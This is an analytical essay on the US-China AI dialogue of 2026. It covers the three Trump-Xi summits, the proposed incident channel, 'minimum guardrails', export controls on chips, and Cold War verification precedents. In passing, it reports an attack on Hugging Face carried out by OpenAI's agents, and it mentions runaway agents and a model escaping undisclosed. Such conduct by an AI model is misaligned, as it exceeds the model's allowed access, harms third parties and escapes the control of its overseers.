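The two governments' conduct in 2026 is more direct evidence of how much they would let each other see than any model could provide. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed that their governments would discuss AI risks and warn each other about serious incidents. The published outcomes do not let either country count the other's chips, test its unreleased models or enter its data centres. That autumn, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips and Beijing drafted controls on its own AI exports.

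### Three summits

American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that both sides published accounts of the meeting but neither announced a concrete project. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue, given the pace of AI and the growing number of incidents.

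Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Semafor reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two governments would use the talks to look for best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". This was an easy topic to start with because both governments fear terrorists and criminals.

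The first session took place in September, during trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry announced it along with tariff cuts and a new trade council (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). In the 1980s, foreign ministries and general staffs handled arms control. Economic officials can bargain over chips and tariffs, but they do not command the armed forces or intelligence agencies whose secrets an inspector might see. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because the Geneva meeting stalled.

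At the Washington summit a few days after that session, the two governments made the dialogue formal and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication. After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, American officials said the two governments had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

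### American and Chinese accounts

The two governments' September texts are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated the wording. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the countries have set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, will hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and will open a channel for "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the passage. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same sentences but uses "AI" instead of "SI" and says the exchange will happen "in" November rather than "by" November.

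The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The difference between their usage and that of researchers is harmless while the governments are only talking, but it would matter in a binding rule because no incident so far has involved superintelligence as researchers define it.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese account adds that Trump named superintelligence, agriculture and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither Xinhua account mentions guardrails, tests before release or military AI.

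The public details of the guardrails and the military agreement come from American interviews. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described the military agreement to CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, attributes two versions of the agreement to him. In one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, while in the other they take part before any "major military operation". The second, narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small strike.

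The public has only Washington's description of the promise. Beijing's silence is not a denial, since Xi's general call for human control fits either version and governments choose what to put in a summary. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an officer who studied a target for an hour would leave much the same record as one who pressed a button without looking. A Tsinghua CISS article considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries identify red lines both can accept.

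### How far the commitments go

Governments can reveal information to each other in steps, each more demanding than the last. The first is notification, in which one government reports an event and the other has to trust the report. In a data exchange, each hands over standing information, such as a list of sites or the results of its own tests. Joint testing goes further, because experts from both countries run the same tests and see the results together. On-site inspection is the most demanding step.

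| Item | What each side would reveal | Step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Its opinions | Below notification | Any duty to disclose facts |
| Incident channel | That something has gone wrong | Notification | Public triggers, contents and staff |
| Exchange on testing before release | How it tests models | Lower end of data exchange | Test results, access to models |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing yet | None | A definition |
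| Humans in military decisions | Nothing | None | A Chinese text, a way to check |

The incident channel is the firmest of these, because both governments have put it in writing. But in September it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

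The plan to discuss testing would reveal the most, though still not very much. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Best practices are methods, so an American official could explain how a laboratory measures hacking skill without revealing that its next model is very good at hacking. Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen do not mention this exchange, so it is uncertain whether it took place.

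### The hotline and the nuclear accidents agreement

Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Those two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States then had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and neither government had to disclose anything about its forces to install the link. A hotline therefore does not depend on parity, and two governments' agreement to have one is weak evidence that they would accept inspection.

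The nuclear accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 is a closer comparison. It required each country to notify the other of certain events, including an accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, and planned missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Permanent offices in both capitals, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, handled these messages and the ones required by the INF Treaty.

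The AI channel would need similar detail to serve a similar purpose. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents called for a message to Beijing. Both governments would also depend on companies to tell them about incidents, because officials cannot report a model's escape if its developer has not disclosed it.

Nuclear notices had the advantage that the other side could often confirm them. Radar would see an unannounced missile, and seismographs would pick up a large explosion. An AI incident inside a company may leave no sign that a foreign government can detect. Let *f* be the chance that the rival finds out anyway, *B* the cost of getting caught hiding the incident, *H* the benefit of the rival's help in containing it, and *L* the harm from whatever the warning reveals, such as an unrepaired software flaw. A government should send the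 warning when

*fB* + *H* > *L*.

If *B* is 10, *H* is 1 and *L* is 5, a warning is worthwhile only when the rival has more than a 40 per cent chance of finding out. The channel would then carry mostly news that the other country was likely to hear anyway. An accident spreading quickly through both countries' networks might be an exception, because the rival's help could be worth more than the secret. Better detection would raise *f* and make the warnings more honest, so even notification works better with some verification.

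Calls on a channel between the United States and China can also go unanswered. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The memorandum on military crisis communication is meant to address this problem, but the September text commits the two militaries only to conclude it as soon as possible.

Notification suits two countries with unequal industries better than inspection does. Both could follow the same rule for reporting incidents, regardless of how many data centres each has. The United States might send more warnings because it has more frontier models, but the difference would reflect where accidents happened.

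### Leadership as a reason for restraint or against it

Trump has linked his reluctance to restrict AI to the American lead. On the morning of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Reuters reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In November he accepted minimum guardrails but said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation that would suppress the technology.

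At the White House, Xi said the two countries had both the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this as some willingness to set boundaries, in contrast to Trump's position. A country trailing in AI has good reason to sound open to limits. But Xi proposed no specific limit, and a general appeal for safety does not commit China to reveal anything.

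Bessent keeps cooperation and competition apart. In September he told CNBC that he wanted protocols on the main dangers, including runaway agents and non-state actors. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On that view, companies decide whether to slow down, and Washington would not promise Beijing that they will. In November he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

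His terms help explain why the two governments could agree. The items from the three summits do not limit the race and reveal almost nothing, so even a small gain in safety makes them worth signing. We can infer little from this about whether either government would accept a deal that limited the race or required it to reveal more.

Chinese officials have welcomed the dialogue and complained about American technology policy. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that officials responded warmly after the Washington summit. A China Daily editorial of 12 November called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. It argued that cooperation should come first and competition should stay within limits. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) expressed optimism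 about the long term and credited the May summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

None of the official Chinese texts from the summits mentions inspection. Some Chinese scholars have suggested steps that would prepare for it or reduce the need for it. The Tsinghua CISS article proposes that think tanks, academics and retired officers continue unofficial talks on risk and crisis decisions until governments are ready. Dong Ting argues for cryptographic proof, which could allow checks with few foreign visitors. These are individual views, and in the accounts of the three summits, no Chinese official has publicly adopted them as terms for the dialogue.

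### Chips and export controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

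Grunewald estimated that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the rule works, it will increase the American lead in compute, where that lead is already largest. Bessent also said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, that China had ordered few of them, and that its own chips were probably many years behind. An official who believes this has little reason to hurry into a deal that gives up part of the lead in exchange for Chinese restraint.

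Licensing also gives Washington information. A data-centre operator that applies for a licence will presumably have to disclose its Chinese customers and how much compute they use, which is close to what ChinaTalk thought Washington could not learn without such a requirement. The United States would get part of what China would declare under a treaty from companies in Malaysia or Singapore, without Beijing's consent and without declaring anything in return. That makes a treaty less necessary for Washington, much as satellites reduced the need for inspectors in SALT I.

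A month earlier, on 16 October, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

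The draft suggests that Beijing thinks some Chinese technology is worth protecting, since a government that considered its own AI hopelessly behind would have little to guard. Beijing may also want something to bargain with. The draft could reduce transparency more than the exemptions suggest. If Chinese officials used licences to hold back the strongest new models, American and British testers could no longer download them, and China and the United States would become more alike in secrecy.

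Experts disagree about how chip controls affect the talks. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical discussions harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep them off the agenda. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

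So far the controls have not stopped the talks. China went ahead with the summit three days after the American announcement, and Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety. This is evidence against the strongest form of Triolo's worry, but only for commitments that require Beijing to give up little. A full list of Chinese chips would be much more sensitive while Washington was using every piece of information about those chips to cut off the supply.

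### First steps or a substitute

The 2026 commitments could be the beginning of verification. Officials who exchange warnings and testing methods would learn each other's vocabulary, where their definitions differ, and who can speak for the other government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years, rather than a single arms-control treaty. That process could produce channels between technical experts and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cyber and biological risks. After the Washington summit, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

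The talks could equally be a substitute for inspection. A dialogue gives both presidents something to announce while American companies keep their lead and Chinese companies keep trying to catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not become a negotiation, because they believe modest talks are more likely to survive. They may be right, but talks that succeeded on these terms would bring the two countries no closer to inspection.

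The Cold War record gives the first reading limited support. Washington and Moscow went from a hotline to notification and then to inspection, but 24 years passed between the hotline and the INF Treaty, which also depended on a new Soviet leader. India and Pakistan stopped partway. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, and in 2005 they agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. Their nuclear arsenals are similar in size, but neither has ever let the other inspect its weapons sites. Notification and data exchange can therefore last for decades without leading to inspection, even between rivals with something close to parity and mutual vulnerability.

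So far, the second reading fits American conduct better, because officials have combined each offer of cooperation with a promise to stay ahead. China's conduct is harder to interpret. Xi has asked for more, but Washington has not yet offered anything that would force China to choose between safety and secrecy.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. In Shenzhen they also agreed to write an action plan for the wider relationship. If the summit or the plan produces a list of incidents that require a warning, a deadline for sending it and a named office in each capital, the channel will roughly match the 1971 agreement. Repeating that AI should stay under human control would add nothing to what they have already agreed.

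The first real warning will be more informative than the rules. A message about an attack already in the news would show only that the line works. If a government reported a serious, embarrassing failure that its rival could not have discovered, that would be the first clear case of either country disclosing something to its own disadvantage.

Washington and Beijing face a similar choice in the testing talks. Chinese experts could run an agreed set of tests on an American model before its release, with American experts present, and American experts could do the same in China. Tests of American models would reveal more, since most leading Chinese models are open anyway. If Washington refused to share even summary results for a closed model, its lead in AI would be a more likely reason than the difficulty of the tests. If Beijing refused access to unreleased models after asking for stronger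 safeguards, that would be good evidence that secrecy mattered more to it than its public statements suggest.

Spending is another sign, because a government that expected to need inspection in a few years would pay now for the trials of monitoring tools on Nvidia and Huawei clusters. Both governments could do this without conceding who is ahead. The nuclear talks did not survive a dispute over Taiwan, so it would also be worth watching whether this dialogue survives the next one. If by the end of 2027 neither government has used the channel to share unwelcome news and the experts have shared no results, it would be reasonable to conclude that the talks have become a substitute for verification.
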